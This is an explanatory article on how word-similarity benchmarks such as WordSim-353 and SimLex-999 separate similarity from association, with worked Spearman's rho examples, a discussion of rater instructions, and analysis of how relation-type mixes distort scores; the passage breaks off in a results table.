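# Similarity, relatedness and relation type in word-similarity benchmarks for language models

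## Similarity, relatedness and the relations between words

A word-similarity benchmark is a list of word pairs, each rated by people for how alike the two words are in meaning. To test a language model or another program that represents words as numbers, researchers use it to compute a similarity value for every pair. The program's score is the correlation between those values and the human ratings. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, describe this as the most common way to evaluate word representations without building them into a larger application. Two well-known benchmarks are WordSim-353, from 2001, and SimLex-999, from 2015, each named for its number of pairs.

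Words can seem alike for different reasons. Cup and mug seem close in meaning because they name similar objects, and cup and coffee because the things they name are often used together. A person's judgment or a model's score may reflect either kind of closeness.

### Similarity, association and relatedness

Hill, Reichart and Korhonen (2015), who introduced the SimLex-999 benchmark, illustrate the difference between similarity and relatedness with two pairs of words. A car is similar to a bike. Both have wheels, carry people and belong to an easily named category, modes of transport. A car is not similar to petrol, which is a liquid. But a car runs on petrol, so the two often occur together, both in the world and in text.

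Similarity is the likeness of the things two words name. It comes in degrees and is strongest for synonyms. Association links words that go together in the world or in text, such as coffee and cup. Relatedness is the broadest term and covers any connection in meaning, including similarity. Car/bike and car/petrol are both related pairs, but only car/bike is similar. Pairs like car/petrol, which are associated but dissimilar, are very important in evaluation because a model of similarity should score them low and a model of association should score them high.

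Usage in the literature is looser than this. Hill and colleagues treat "relatedness" as a name for association, along with "topical similarity" and "domain similarity", and Jurafsky and Martin also use relatedness and association to mean the same thing. Readers of a paper that reports results on "relatedness" have to check whether the term includes similar pairs.

The classic account of what makes two things alike is the psychologist Amos Tversky's contrast model, which *The Emotional Facet of Subjective and Neural Indices of Similarity* summarises. In this model, shared features make two things more similar, and features that only one of them has make them less similar. A car and a bike are more similar because of their wheels and purpose, and less similar because of the engine, doors and pedals. A car and petrol share almost no features, so their similarity is low.

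### Relation types

Similarity and association are matters of degree. Linguists also sort word pairs by the specific link between the words, and a finer-grained evaluation needs these relation types.

| Relation type | The link | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Synonymy | The words mean the same, or nearly | couch, sofa |
| Antonymy | The words are opposites | hot, cold |
| Hypernymy | One word names a category to which the other belongs | animal, dog |
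| Cohyponymy | Both words name members of one category | dog, cat |
| Meronymy | One word names a part of what the other names | blade, knife |
| Association | The things go together, with none of the links above | coffee, cup |
| None | No evident link | hole, agreement |

*Animal* is a hypernym of *dog*, *dog* and *cat* are cohyponyms, and *blade* is a meronym of *knife*. A random pair is two words matched by chance, with no evident link between them.

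Under Jurafsky and Martin's strict definition, two words are synonyms if either can replace the other in any sentence without changing the conditions under which the sentence is true. They add that probably no two words are identical in meaning in every respect. For example, "water" and "H2O" name the same substance, but "H2O" would be out of place in a hiking guide. In practice, synonyms are words with roughly the same meaning.

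Antonyms are awkward because they share so much. Hot and cold both describe temperature and differ only in which end of the scale they pick out, so whether they count as similar depends on what the raters hear beforehand. (The instructions for WordSim-353 asked people to treat antonyms as similar.)

In this scheme, association is both a quantity and a label. Cohyponyms such as car and bike can be strongly associated, but the label "association" is only for pairs with no other relation.

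### Embeddings and cosine similarity

Most models represent a word by an embedding, a list of numbers (a vector) derived from large amounts of text, rather than by a list of features. This approach is based on the distributional hypothesis, an idea going back to linguists of the 1950s that words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings.

Jurafsky and Martin show the simplest version with counts from Wikipedia. They take three context words, *pie*, *data* and *computer*, and count how often each occurs within a few words of the target word. *Cherry* gets the vector (442, 8, 2), *digital* gets (5, 1683, 1670) and *information* gets (5, 3982, 3325). The vector for *information* looks more like the one for *digital* than the one for *cherry*.

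Cosine similarity puts a number on that impression. It is the cosine of the angle between two vectors **v** and **w**:

cos(**v**, **w**) = (**v** · **w**) / (|**v**| |**w**|)

The numerator is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two vectors, and the denominator is the product of their lengths. Without the division by length, common words would look similar to everything because their counts are larger. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. It is 0.996 for *information* and *digital*, and 0.018 for *information* and *cherry*.

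Practical embeddings are shorter than full count vectors, typically 50 to 1,000 numbers, and the individual numbers have no clear interpretation. The word2vec method trains a small classifier to tell a word's real neighbours in text from randomly chosen words, then uses the classifier's internal weights as the vectors. GloVe, another popular method, starts from co-occurrence statistics for the whole collection of text. Both produce static embeddings, with one fixed vector per word, so *mouse* has the same vector whether it means the rodent or the computer device. Newer text-embedding models are neural networks that turn any text, including a single word, into one vector. Cosine works the same way on these vectors.

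All of these methods represent words using the contexts in which they appear. *Car* and *petrol* appear in many of the same contexts, so their vectors should have a fairly high cosine even though a car is nothing like petrol.

### From cosines to a score

To score a model on a benchmark, an evaluator computes the cosine for every pair and compares the results with the gold ratings, the average human score for each pair. The raw numbers are hard to compare directly, since people usually rate on a scale from 0 to 10 and cosines run from −1 to 1. The usual solution is to compare only the order. The evaluator ranks the pairs from highest to lowest by gold rating, ranks them again by cosine, and computes Spearman's rho, a correlation between the two rankings:

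ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of pairs and d is the difference between a pair's two ranks. Rho is 1 when the two orders agree exactly, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 when they are unrelated.

Here is a benchmark of four pairs, with invented numbers:

| Pair | Gold rating | Rank | Cosine | Rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cup, mug | 9.0 | 1 | 0.80 | 1 | 0 |
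| car, bike | 6.0 | 2 | 0.45 | 3 | 1 |
| car, petrol | 2.0 | 3 | 0.60 | 2 | 1 |
| hole, agreement | 0.5 | 4 | 0.05 | 4 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 2, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 2)/(4 × 15) = 0.8.

The short formula is exact only if no two pairs tie. Ties are common in human ratings, and statistical software handles them automatically by giving tied pairs the average of the ranks they occupy and then computing an ordinary (Pearson) correlation on the ranks.

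### How far similarity and association overlap

Similar things are often also associated, which makes it harder to catch a model that confuses similarity with association. Cars and bikes, for example, have features in common and are both found on roads. Hill and colleagues measured this overlap with two large resources, one for similarity and one for association.

To measure similarity, they used WordNet, a hand-built database of English that groups synonyms into sets and arranges the sets in a hierarchy of categories. Their measure, which Wu and Palmer devised in 1994, runs from 0 to 1. It finds the most specific category that covers both words, doubles that category's depth in the hierarchy, and divides by the sum of the two words' depths. Dog and cat score high because they share a fairly specific category, while car and petrol score low because they share only categories near the top,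 something like "physical object or substance". If a word has several senses, the measure uses the closest pair of senses.

For association, they used the University of South Florida free-association norms, which Nelson, McEvoy and Schreiber published in 2004. Participants saw a cue word and wrote down the first associated or meaningfully related word that came to mind. More than ten people responded to each of the 5,000 cues. The strength of an association is the share of people who gave that answer, and the collection holds over 72,000 cue-answer pairs. For instance, a third of the people who saw *sheriff* wrote *police*.

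Across these pairs, association strength and WordNet closeness had a Spearman correlation of 0.65, so the words that come to mind most readily do tend to name similar things. Yet more than 10% of the pairs, which is over 7,000 of them, scored below 0.25 for closeness. Some of these are strong associations:

| Pair | Association strength | WordNet closeness |
|---|---|---|
| quart, milk | 0.462 | 0.235 |
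| refrigerator, food | 0.424 | 0.235 |
| sheriff, police | 0.333 | 0.133 |
| colonel, army | 0.303 | 0.111 |

The words in such pairs are linked in different ways. A refrigerator stores food, a sheriff is part of the police, *gravy* and *boat* form the name of a serving dish, and *wiggle* and *giggle* are linked mainly by rhyme.

Both figures depend on the resources used to compute them. WordNet closeness is a proxy for human judgement. It agreed well with people's ratings on one small similarity-focused set, but it can understate similarity. WordNet places sheriff and police far apart in its hierarchy because a sheriff is a person and the police are an organisation, yet many people would probably rate the pair as more similar than 0.133. The norms contain only pairs that somebody produced, so the 0.65 describes how the two notions vary together only among words that already have some association.

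The overlap is also uneven. Associated but dissimilar pairs are easy to think of, because different things often interact. Hill and colleagues found it much harder to think of similar pairs that are not associated, and their example is a common word with a rare synonym, camel and dromedary. *The Tug of War between Taxonomic and Thematic Relations in Young Toddlers* adds pig and horse, two animals that people do not readily associate. It also lists pairs such as couch and potato, whose association comes from a stock phrase rather than from similarity or a shared situation.

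### Taxonomic and thematic relations

Psychologists make much the same distinction between taxonomic and thematic relations. Taxonomic relations rest on shared features or a shared category, and thematic relations on things occurring together in the same events. *Neural underpinnings of thematic and taxonomic processing in indirect semantic priming* (Xiao, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples car/truck and car/gasoline, almost the same pairs that Hill and colleagues use.

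Their experiment started with 50 brands, each with its main product. For Boeing, the product was an airliner, which the researchers paired with a taxonomic match (helicopter), a thematic match (suitcase) and an unrelated item (shirt). Twenty-one people rated each item against the main product on two scales from 1 to 7. One scale measured how far the two belong to the same category or share features, and the other measured how far they are related or complement each other.

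| Match to the main product | Same category or features | Related or complementary |
|---|---|---|
| Taxonomic (helicopter) | 5.00 | 4.32 |
| Thematic (suitcase) | 4.14 | 5.07 |
| Unrelated (shirt) | 1.93 | 1.97 |

Raters scored taxonomic pairs, such as helicopter and airliner, highest for similarity, and pairs such as suitcase and airliner highest for relatedness, so people can tell similarity from relatedness. But each kind of pair also scored well above the unrelated items on the other scale. The taxonomic pairs' 4.32 for relatedness is unsurprising, since a helicopter and an airliner are plainly related. The other pairs' 4.14 for similarity is more informative. Suitcases and airliners share few features and no obvious category, yet raters still scored such pairs within a point of the taxonomic ones.

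In the main part of the study, 19 students saw a brand name followed by a product name or a made-up word, and had to decide whether the second item was a real word. Meanwhile, the researchers recorded the N400, an electrical brain response that psychologists take as a sign of how hard it is to fit a word's meaning into its context. Thematic matches produced a smaller N400 than unrelated products did, but taxonomic matches did not. The sample was small, the domain is rather specialized, and earlier studies of this sort conflict with each other. Psychologists also still disagree about whether the two kinds of knowledge depend on separate memory systems, as *A Pupillometric Examination of Cognitive Control in Taxonomic and Thematic Semantic Memory* explains. Benchmark designers can leave that question open, because they need only the difference that people show in their ratings and some idea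 of how much the two kinds of relation blur together there.

Other work suggests that the distinction between similarity and relatedness is quite blurred. People tend to judge thematically related things, such as milk and jam, as more similar than other pairs. *The Emotional Facet* calls this finding widely known and counts it as a limit of Tversky's model, which does not account for relations between things. Models that learn from text can show the same tendency. In *Different influences on lexical priming for integrative, thematic, and taxonomic relations*, people's ratings of thematic relatedness had only a marginal correlation with feature similarity, but they rose with the cosines from latent semantic analysis, an early method for deriving word vectors from text.

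### A high score for the wrong reason

In the four-pair benchmark above, the model scored 0.8 despite placing car/petrol above car/bike, which is a mistake if the aim is similarity. If the raters had scored any connection at all and had themselves put car/petrol above car/bike, the same cosines would have earned a perfect 1, and a rival model with the two pairs in the right order for similarity would have scored 0.8. Something close to this happens in WordSim-353, where coffee and cup have a higher rating than car and train. A developer who reads the resulting correlation as evidence that a model captures similarity may be looking at a model that captures association, and may pass over one that captures similarity better. Rho cannot distinguish the two because it depends only on how well two orderings agree, whatever notion of closeness produced them.

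## Checking what a benchmark's ratings measure

A developer can find out which kind of closeness a benchmark rewards before running any model on it, by checking the question the raters answered and the list of pairs. The question may differ from what the benchmark's name suggests. In the list, the low-rated pairs are especially important. If they are all unrelated words, like king and cabbage, a model of association will put them at the bottom just as a model of similarity would. The benchmark then can't distinguish the two models, however well the raters understood the question.

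Four commonly used benchmarks differ in both respects. Agreement in the table is the typical correlation between two people's ratings of the same pairs.

| Benchmark | Pairs | Source of the pairs | What raters judged | Agreement | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RG-65 (1965) | 65 | Mostly concrete words | "Similarity of meaning" | 0.85 | Associated but dissimilar pairs |
| WordSim-353 (2001) | 353 | Undisclosed, apart from 30 pairs from an older study | A "similarity score" on a scale of relatedness | 0.61 | Low ratings for associated but dissimilar pairs |
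| MEN (2012) | 3,000 | Words from an image collection | Relatedness, by comparison with other pairs | 0.68, between two of its creators | Low ratings for associated but dissimilar pairs; abstract words |
| SimLex-999 (2015) | 999 | 900 from free-association norms, 99 random | Similarity, explained through synonyms | 0.67 | Similar pairs with no association; pairs that mix parts of speech |

### Three older benchmarks

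For RG-65, Rubenstein and Goodenough asked 15 people to rate the "similarity of meaning" of 65 word pairs. This is the right question for a test of similarity, but the choice of pairs weakens the test. Hill and colleagues found that none of the low-rated pairs are associated. The high-rated pairs are similar, and similar things are usually associated too, so a model that captured only association could reproduce most of the ranking. The set is also too small to cover much of the vocabulary.

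WordSim-353's instructions to raters mix similarity with relatedness. Its creators asked for a "similarity score" from 0 to 10 but labelled the ends of the scale "totally unrelated" and "VERY closely related". They also told raters to count antonyms as similar, because opposites belong to the same domain or describe the same feature. Gabrilovich (2002), one of the creators, also mixes the terms in *The WordSimilarity-353 Test Collection*, where he describes the numbers as similarity judgements and then says the raters' task was to estimate relatedness. Thirteen people with near-native English rated 153 of the pairs, and sixteen rated the other 200.

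The raters seem to have followed the labels on the scale. In WordSim-353, telephone and communication average 7.5, and clothes and closet average 8.0. Clothes and closet get 1.96 in SimLex-999, while coast and shore, which are similar as well as related, get about 9 in both benchmarks. According to Hill and colleagues, no associated but dissimilar pair in WordSim-353 has a low rating. They also list published papers that call WordSim-353 or MEN a similarity data set, so the name has misled researchers.

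Bruni and colleagues use both "similarity" and "relatedness" to describe MEN, but they explicitly asked their raters to judge relatedness. One rater compared each pair with 50 other pairs, choosing the more related pair each time, and the pair's score is the number of comparisons it won. Because only one person judged each pair, nobody can compute agreement between raters in the usual way. The agreement of 0.68 in the table comes from two of MEN's creators, who rated the pairs themselves, and Hill and colleagues suspect that ordinary raters would agree somewhat less. MEN's question has no obvious flaw as a test of relatedness, but reporting a MEN score as evidence about similarity is a problem.

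A program might be able to detect what a benchmark measures without relying on the instructions given to raters. Costa and Leal tested a similar idea in *Semantic measures* with nine benchmarks, four meant for similarity and five for relatedness. They took five measures that score a word pair by the path between the two words in WordNet, and built a similarity version of each that follows only category links and a relatedness version that follows all links. If the benchmarks are labeled correctly, the similarity versions should correlate better with the similarity benchmarks, and the relatedness versions with the relatedness benchmarks.

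The five measures often failed to identify whether a benchmark rates similarity or relatedness. With WordNet 2.1 and 3.0, all five misclassified MEN. With WordNet 3.1, four of the five classified MEN correctly, but four now misclassified SimLex-999, whose instructions separate similarity from relatedness more carefully than most. Costa and Leal conclude that researchers may be confusing the two notions. That is probably true, but these results don't support it very well, because classifications that change with the WordNet version suggest that the measures are too crude for the task. Reading a benchmark's instructions is a quicker and more informative way to check what its ratings measure.

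### How SimLex-999 separates similarity from association

To get associated but dissimilar pairs with low ratings, Hill and colleagues used the free-association norms, whose pairs vary widely in similarity. They removed pairs with multi-word items or capital letters and sampled 900 of the rest.

The other 99 pairs are random recombinations of words from the 900 associated pairs. The researchers excluded any combination that occurred in the norms and required that both words had gone through the norming procedure. Otherwise, a pair could be missing from the norms only because participants had never been asked to respond to its words.

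The final list consists of 666 noun pairs, 222 verb pairs and 111 adjective pairs. Hill and colleagues also spread the pairs evenly over four classes of concreteness, because earlier benchmarks had heavily favoured words for things one can see and touch. In ordinary English, 72% of nouns and verbs are more abstract than *war*.

SimLex-999 takes 900 of its pairs from association norms and matches the words in the rest at random, which rarely produces similar pairs. It therefore includes almost no pairs like camel and dromedary, which are similar but hardly associated. The benchmark can show whether a model treats association as similarity, but it provides little evidence of whether a model recognises similarity without association between the words.

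The instructions contain no formal definition of similarity. Hill and colleagues thought that a definition would need separate clauses for different kinds of word and would make the task harder, so they explained the idea through examples:

| What raters read | Examples |
|---|---|
| Synonyms | cup/mug, glasses/spectacles, envy/jealousy |
| Nearly synonyms, so very similar | alligator/crocodile, love/affection, frog/toad |
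| Related but not very similar | car/tyre, car/motorway, car/crash |

Raters who were unsure were asked to think back to the synonyms and consider how close the pair came to being synonymous. Before starting, they had to pick the most similar of three associated pairs, such as bread/butter, bread/toast and stale/bread, where the right answer is bread/toast. Similar questions appeared during the survey to check that raters had not gone back to judging association.

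Five hundred self-declared native speakers living in the United States rated the pairs through Amazon's crowdsourcing service, Mechanical Turk. Each person rated 119 pairs on a slider from 0 to 6, in groups of six or seven. Each group after the first began with the last pair of the previous one, to keep people's use of the scale consistent. Everyone rated 20 pairs in common, which showed the researchers who generally rated high or low. They shifted the ratings of 32 such people by one point, then excluded 99 participants, most of them for disagreeing too much with the rest and six for failing a checkpoint question. Every pair still had at least 36 ratings, and the researchers averaged these and rescaled the averages to a range of 0 to 10 to produce the gold ratings.

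Any two raters' scores correlated at 0.67 on average, compared with 0.61 for WordSim-353 by the same method. Some of the gap may come from excluding people who disagreed, so it is weak evidence that similarity is easier to rate than relatedness. But it does suggest that people can rate similarity about as consistently as relatedness without much training, which was in some doubt. Of the raters who left comments, 78% described the task as clear or easy.

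Agreement was 0.79 for adjectives, 0.72 for verbs and 0.61 for nouns. Hill and colleagues are unsure why, but they suggest that many adjective pairs lie on a single scale, such as freezing, cold, warm and hot, where distance is easy to judge. Nouns are connected in more varied ways. The instructions also gave no rule for cohyponyms such as knife and fork, which appear frequently. Someone thinking of cutlery in general may call them similar, while someone comparing one piece of cutlery with another may notice mainly the differences. An average rating of 5 for such a pair could therefore combine ratings of 8 from some people and 2 from others.

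### Agreement as a ceiling

Researchers commonly treat agreement between annotators as the highest score a model can sensibly reach. They reason that if two people's ratings correlate at only 0.61, a model that scores above 0.61 must be fitting noise. On this view, WordSim-353 could no longer measure improvement when Hill and colleagues wrote, because one published model had already reached 0.713.

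This comparison isn't fair, because a model's score is its correlation with the average rating, and an average over many people is much less noisy than one person's ratings. Hill and colleagues therefore also compute how well a single rater correlates with the average of all the others. This correlation is 0.756 for WordSim-353, so the model that scores 0.713 does slightly worse than a typical person. For SimLex-999, the correlation is 0.78.

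Even 0.756 is not a true limit. Suppose that each rating consists of a judgement common to all raters plus an independent personal error, and that any two raters correlate at r. Then the average of k raters correlates with the common judgement at

√(kr / (1 + (k − 1)r))

With r = 0.61 and k = 13, as in the smaller part of WordSim-353, the formula gives about 0.98. A model that had the common judgement exactly right could score that high. The formula is for ordinary correlations, so it is only approximate for Spearman's rho. On WordSim-353, a model at 0.61 predicts the average rating less well than a typical person does, a model at 0.76 predicts it about as well, and a model at 0.9 predicts it better than almost anybody.

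An evaluator who reports a "human ceiling" should therefore also report the method used to calculate it. The two usual methods give results that differ by more than 0.1 on both benchmarks, which is as large as many of the differences between models. None of these figures shows whether the raters answered the intended question, because people can agree closely about relatedness even on a benchmark named for similarity.

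### Rating the same pairs under new instructions

Hill and colleagues tested whether people rate word pairs by a fixed sense of closeness, regardless of the instructions. They recruited another 100 people to rate the WordSim-353 pairs with the SimLex-999 instructions and survey format, and the mean rating fell from 5.91 to 4.07.

A drop in the mean rating need not change how models score on a benchmark, because only the order of the pairs counts. The old and new ratings correlated at 0.76 over all the pairs. Hill and colleagues then computed the correlation separately on two subsets of WordSim-353 defined by other researchers, one of similar pairs and one of pairs that are only associated, with the same unrelated pairs added to both. It was 0.73 on the similarity subset but only 0.38 on the relatedness subset (0.37 in the paper's own figure). The new instructions left the order of the similar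 pairs mostly intact but changed the order of the associated pairs much more, as one would expect if the original raters had been giving credit for association.

One sentence in the description of the experiment conflicts with this, because it describes ratings as dropping far more on the similarity part. But the next sentence cites the experiment as evidence that the associated but dissimilar pairs accounted for much of the drop, so the names of the two parts were probably swapped. The correlations do not depend on the conflicting sentence, and they support the argument.

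There is also a gap in the design, because the experiment changed two things at once. The raters were new as well as the instructions, and the new raters might have given lower ratings under any wording. Tomáš Kliegr and Ondřej Zamazal later collected the data needed to check this, in a study that Kliegr (2018) reprints in *Interpretable Data Analysis with Entity-based Text Representations and Rule-based Models*. They had crowdsourced raters score the WordSim-353 pairs three times, under the original instructions and under two new sets. Here are some of the pairs whose scores they list:

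| Pair | Original ratings | New raters, original instructions | New raters, "interchangeable" | New raters, "similar" defined explicitly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arafat, terror | 7.65 | 3.06 | 1.62 | 3.13 |
| jaguar, cat | 7.42 | 6.44 | 5.14 | 4.98 |
| cup, coffee | 6.58 | 5.06 | 3.77 | 4.36 |
| precedent, antecedent | 6.04 | 4.00 | 4.79 | 4.60 |
| king, cabbage | 0.23 | 0.64 | 0.34 | 1.26 |

Changing the raters alone lowered the rating for cup and coffee by 1.5 points. It lowered Arafat and terror by more than 4, probably because the first raters were students in Israel and the new ones came from ten countries. The interchangeability wording lowered cup and coffee by another 1.3 points, but it lowered jaguar and cat, which really are similar, by the same amount. So on these two pairs the new wording didn't separate similarity from association any better. Five hand-picked pairs can't settle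 the matter for the whole list, but they do show that changing the raters caused part of the drop from 5.91 to 4.07. The split between 0.73 and 0.38 is better evidence that wording matters, because a change of raters alone should have affected both parts about equally.

### Are antonyms similar?

SimLex-999 does not have WordSim-353's rule that antonyms count as similar. Its raters judged how close two words were to being synonyms, and opposites are about as far from being synonyms as related words can be. The average rating is 0.60 for "smart" and "dumb" and 1.38 for "leave" and "enter".

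*De-Conflated Semantic Representations* (2016) compares ratings of antonyms with those of loosely related pairs. In SimLex-999, sunset and sunrise get 2.47, the same as head and nail, and man and woman get 3.33, less than succeed and try. The researchers also divided their own system's similarity score by five whenever WordNet listed the two words as antonyms, which raised Spearman's rho on SimLex-999 from 0.517 to 0.590. The change brought the scores closer to the raters' treatment of antonyms without improving the system's representation of meaning.

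Kliegr and Zamazal think this view is too narrow for some purposes. They argue that antonyms such as *hot* and *cold* are alike in every respect except one, and several researchers in linguistics and psychology therefore class antonymy as a kind of similarity. But Hill and colleagues had in mind applications such as thesauri and translation, and a thesaurus that offered *cold* as a substitute for *hot* would be useless.

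Kliegr and Zamazal propose interchangeability as an alternative to synonymy. Two words are similar to the extent that one can replace the other in a sentence without making it ungrammatical or unacceptable, even if the sentence changes its meaning or becomes false. Hot and cold count as similar because "the soup is hot" and "the soup is cold" are both acceptable sentences. Synonyms and cohyponyms also count as similar, while car and petrol mostly should not. They hoped raters would find this more natural than working through a list of relations. The explicit instructions, by comparison, told raters that synonymy, antonymy and hypernymy all count as similarity, and gave examples of each.

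Among native speakers, agreement was 0.64 under the original WordSim-353 instructions, 0.47 under the explicit ones and 0.45 under interchangeability. Kliegr and Zamazal prefer interchangeability to the explicit list because its agreement is higher in the final data, 0.43 against 0.35, but that advantage comes from raters from non-English-speaking countries. The vague original question produced the most agreement, so a benchmark designer can't choose the best wording by agreement alone. When Kliegr and Zamazal repeated the comparison in Czech on translated SimLex-999 pairs, the interchangeability wording did almost as well as the SimLex-999 wording, at 0.58 against 0.61.

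Kliegr and Zamazal see a sign that the new ratings are closer to similarity in their correlation with a WordNet-based similarity measure, which rose from 0.30 to 0.47. Here too, the change of raters explains part of the rise, since the correlation was already 0.38 with new raters and the old instructions. The new wording accounts for the remaining gain of about 0.09, which is modest but in the right direction.

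Interchangeability also has a weakness, because it depends on the sentence. Almost any two nouns for things in a shop can replace each other in "she bought a ___", but far fewer can in "the ___ barked". The instructions can hardly list every sentence, so raters have to decide which ones to imagine. This may be one reason for the lower agreement.

More recent instructions deal with antonyms by splitting them up. *Disentangling Similarity and Relatedness in Topic Models* (2026) contains a prompt for a language model that scores word pairs on two separate scales, one for similarity and one for relatedness. It distinguishes three sorts of opposites:

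| Sort of opposite | Example | Relatedness (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| True antonyms | hot/cold | 0.30–0.45 |
| Reversed actions | cork/uncork | 0.40–0.55 |
| Roles that define each other | buyer/seller | 0.65–0.80 |

The prompt also puts synonyms low on relatedness, so "relatedness" there means something close to association and excludes similarity. MEN's raters could count synonyms as highly related, so its scores and these measure different quantities, although both are called relatedness. With separate scales, a designer doesn't have to give opposites a single number, but still has to decide where they go on each scale, and a language model that follows the prompt will reproduce that decision.

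If a benchmark's creators have published their instructions, the rule for rating antonyms is usually easy to find. *Measuring semantic similarity by Word INterchangeability*, the download page for Kliegr and Zamazal's English ratings, includes the guidelines in the same file as the scores. Where the instructions are missing, a few ratings for plain opposites such as hot/cold or smart/dumb will generally reveal the rule.

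## How a mix of relations distorts a single correlation

Even if every rater follows instructions to judge only similarity, a single correlation over the whole list depends on how many pairs of each relation type the list contains. The same model can therefore get a poor score on one list and an excellent score on another.

### An invented example with nine pairs

The pairs, ranks and models in this example are all invented. The list has three similar pairs, three associated but dissimilar pairs and three random pairs, and the gold ratings put them in that order. Ranks run from 9 for the most similar pair down to 1. (The four-pair example earlier counted from the top, but rho comes out the same either way.)

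| Pair | Kind | Gold rank | Model 1 rank | d² | Model 2 rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| couch, sofa | Similar | 9 | 6 | 9 | 7 | 4 |
| cup, mug | Similar | 8 | 5 | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| car, bike | Similar | 7 | 4 | 9 | 9 | 4 |
| sheriff, police | Associated | 6 | 9 | 9 | 4 | 4 |
| coffee, cup | Associated | 5 | 8 | 9 | 5 | 0 |
| car, petrol | Associated | 4 | 7 | 9 | 6 | 4 |
| hole, agreement | Random | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
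| lamp, treaty | Random | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| spoon, opinion | Random | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Sum | | | | 54 | | 24 |

Model 1 puts every associated pair above every similar pair and gets everything else right. Six pairs are each three places off, so the squared differences add up to 54 and

ρ = 1 − (6 × 54)/(9 × 80) = 0.55

Model 1 is wrong in all nine comparisons between a similar pair and an associated one, which are the comparisons that matter most in a test of similarity. It still scores 0.55, which a developer might take for moderate success at similarity. The score is this high because 18 of the 36 possible comparisons between the nine pairs are between a random pair and a pair of another kind. Model 1 gets all 18 right, as would almost any model that has learned which words go together.

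Without the three random pairs, Model 1 makes the same errors but gets ρ = 1 − (6 × 54)/(6 × 35) = −0.54. With six random pairs instead of three, still ordered correctly at the bottom, it gets ρ = 1 − (6 × 54)/(12 × 143) = 0.81.

The effect has a simple formula. Suppose a list of n pairs contains a similar pairs and b associated ones, and a model swaps the two groups as Model 1 does. Each similar pair then drops b places and each associated pair rises a places, so the squared differences add up to ab² + ba², or ab(a + b), and

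ρ = 1 − 6ab(a + b) / (n(n² − 1))

Each random pair that a model ranks correctly raises its Spearman correlation, because it increases the number of pairs without adding any ranking error. On a list of 1,000 pairs with 100 similar, 100 associated and 800 random ones, a model that ranked every associated pair above every similar one, but otherwise ordered the list correctly, would score 0.99.

Model 2 has the opposite fault. It keeps the three groups in the right order but reverses the order inside each of them, and it scores 0.80. Here is how both models do as the number of random pairs changes:

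| Random pairs on the list | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.54 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| 6 | 0.81 | 0.70 |

With six random pairs, Model 1 scores higher than Model 2, although anyone building a thesaurus would much prefer Model 2. Model 2 falls behind because it puts the six random pairs in the wrong order, and rho counts those errors like any others. They shouldn't count for much, because it's hard to see what the order of such pairs reflects about meaning. In WordSim-353, for example, king and cabbage are rated 0.23, professor and cucumber 0.31, and chord and smile 0.54. A real model would probably order such pairs haphazardly rather than backwards. Model 2 would then average about 0.82 with six random pairs, level with Model 1, which still wouldn't reflect the difference between them well.

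A model's score on a mixed list therefore depends partly on which pairs the list contains. A score of 0.8 on one benchmark and 0.6 on another may reflect different shares of easy pairs rather than a difference in what the model has learned. Random pairs are still useful, since a model that can't rank them at the bottom has a serious flaw, but a few are enough to show that.

### Dividing WordSim-353 by relation

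One remedy is to score different kinds of pairs separately. Agirre, Alfonseca and colleagues (2009) did this for WordSim-353 in *A Study on Similarity and Relatedness Using Distributional and WordNet-based Approaches*. Ideally, they would have had separate ratings from people given precise instructions to judge either similarity or relatedness. No such ratings existed, so they kept the old ones and sorted the pairs by hand.

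Two people labelled every pair as identical words, synonyms, antonyms, hypernym and member, part and whole, or none of these. They chose the same label for 80% of the pairs. Their kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for matches by chance, was 0.77. Agirre and colleagues then used the labels and the original ratings to form three groups:

| Group | Label | Original rating | Pairs | Examples |
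|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | Identical, synonyms, antonyms, hypernymy (and cohyponyms) | Any | 100 | coast/shore, tiger/cat |
| Related | Part and whole | Any | 9 | computer/keyboard |
| Related | None of these | Above 5 | 140 | cup/coffee, closet/clothes |
| Unrelated | None of these | 5 or below | 103 | king/cabbage, car/flight |

The counts come from the released label files, reproduced in Reichelt (2024), *Restore word pair similarity files*. They total 352 because the original list contains the pair "money" and "cash" twice.

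The "similarity" part of the benchmark contains 203 pairs that are either similar or unrelated, and the "relatedness" part contains 252 that are either related or unrelated. The 103 unrelated pairs therefore belong to both parts, as R Documentation's *Similarity Ratings for 351 Noun Pairs* notes. "Related" here excludes similar pairs, so it mostly means associated.

The annotators had no label for unrelated words. In the released files, the label "topically related, but none of the above" covers both cup/coffee and king/cabbage, and only the rating cut-off of 5 separates them. As a result, some pairs with an obvious link count as unrelated because their ratings fall just short, such as car and flight (4.94) or coast and hill (4.38). Agirre and colleagues found that one of their WordNet-based methods did badly on the similarity part but well on the similar pairs alone, and they suspect that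 loosely related pairs in the unrelated group caused this.

The cut-off also does not change the relatedness part, which includes the pairs on both sides. The cut-off only keeps the 140 associated but dissimilar pairs, such as closet and clothes (8.00), out of the similarity part. Including them would have made the similarity part a hard test.

Some pairs in the similar group are doubtful too. The paper's description of the labels omits cohyponyms, but 41 of the 100 similar pairs have that label in the released files. Most are reasonable, such as vodka/gin, but they also include bread/butter and lobster/wine. In SimLex-999, raters had to reject bread/butter, among other options, before they could start.

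### What the two parts showed

Agirre and colleagues compared several ways of computing similarity, two of which used the same collection of four billion web pages, about 1.6 trillion words. The bag-of-words method counts the words that occur near the target word and ignores their positions. It gives *movie* and *star* similar vectors because they appear in the same passages. The context-window method treats the whole string of words around the target as a single context, with a gap in place of the target. It gives words similar vectors if they can fill the same gaps. For example, *grin* and *smile* both fill the gap in "he had a giant * on his face and", but *movie* and *star* can seldom fill the same gap.

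Two other methods start a random walk from each word through WordNet's network of links and compare where the two walks tend to end up. One follows only the links between concepts, most of which connect a category with its members. The other also follows links from each concept to the concepts in its definition.

The table gives Spearman's rho with 95% confidence intervals, which show how uncertain each figure is given the number of pairs.

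| Method | All of WordSim-353 | Similarity part | Relatedness part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context windows | 0.60 (0.53 to 0.66) | 0.77 (0.71 to 0.82) | 0.46 (0.36 to 0.55) |
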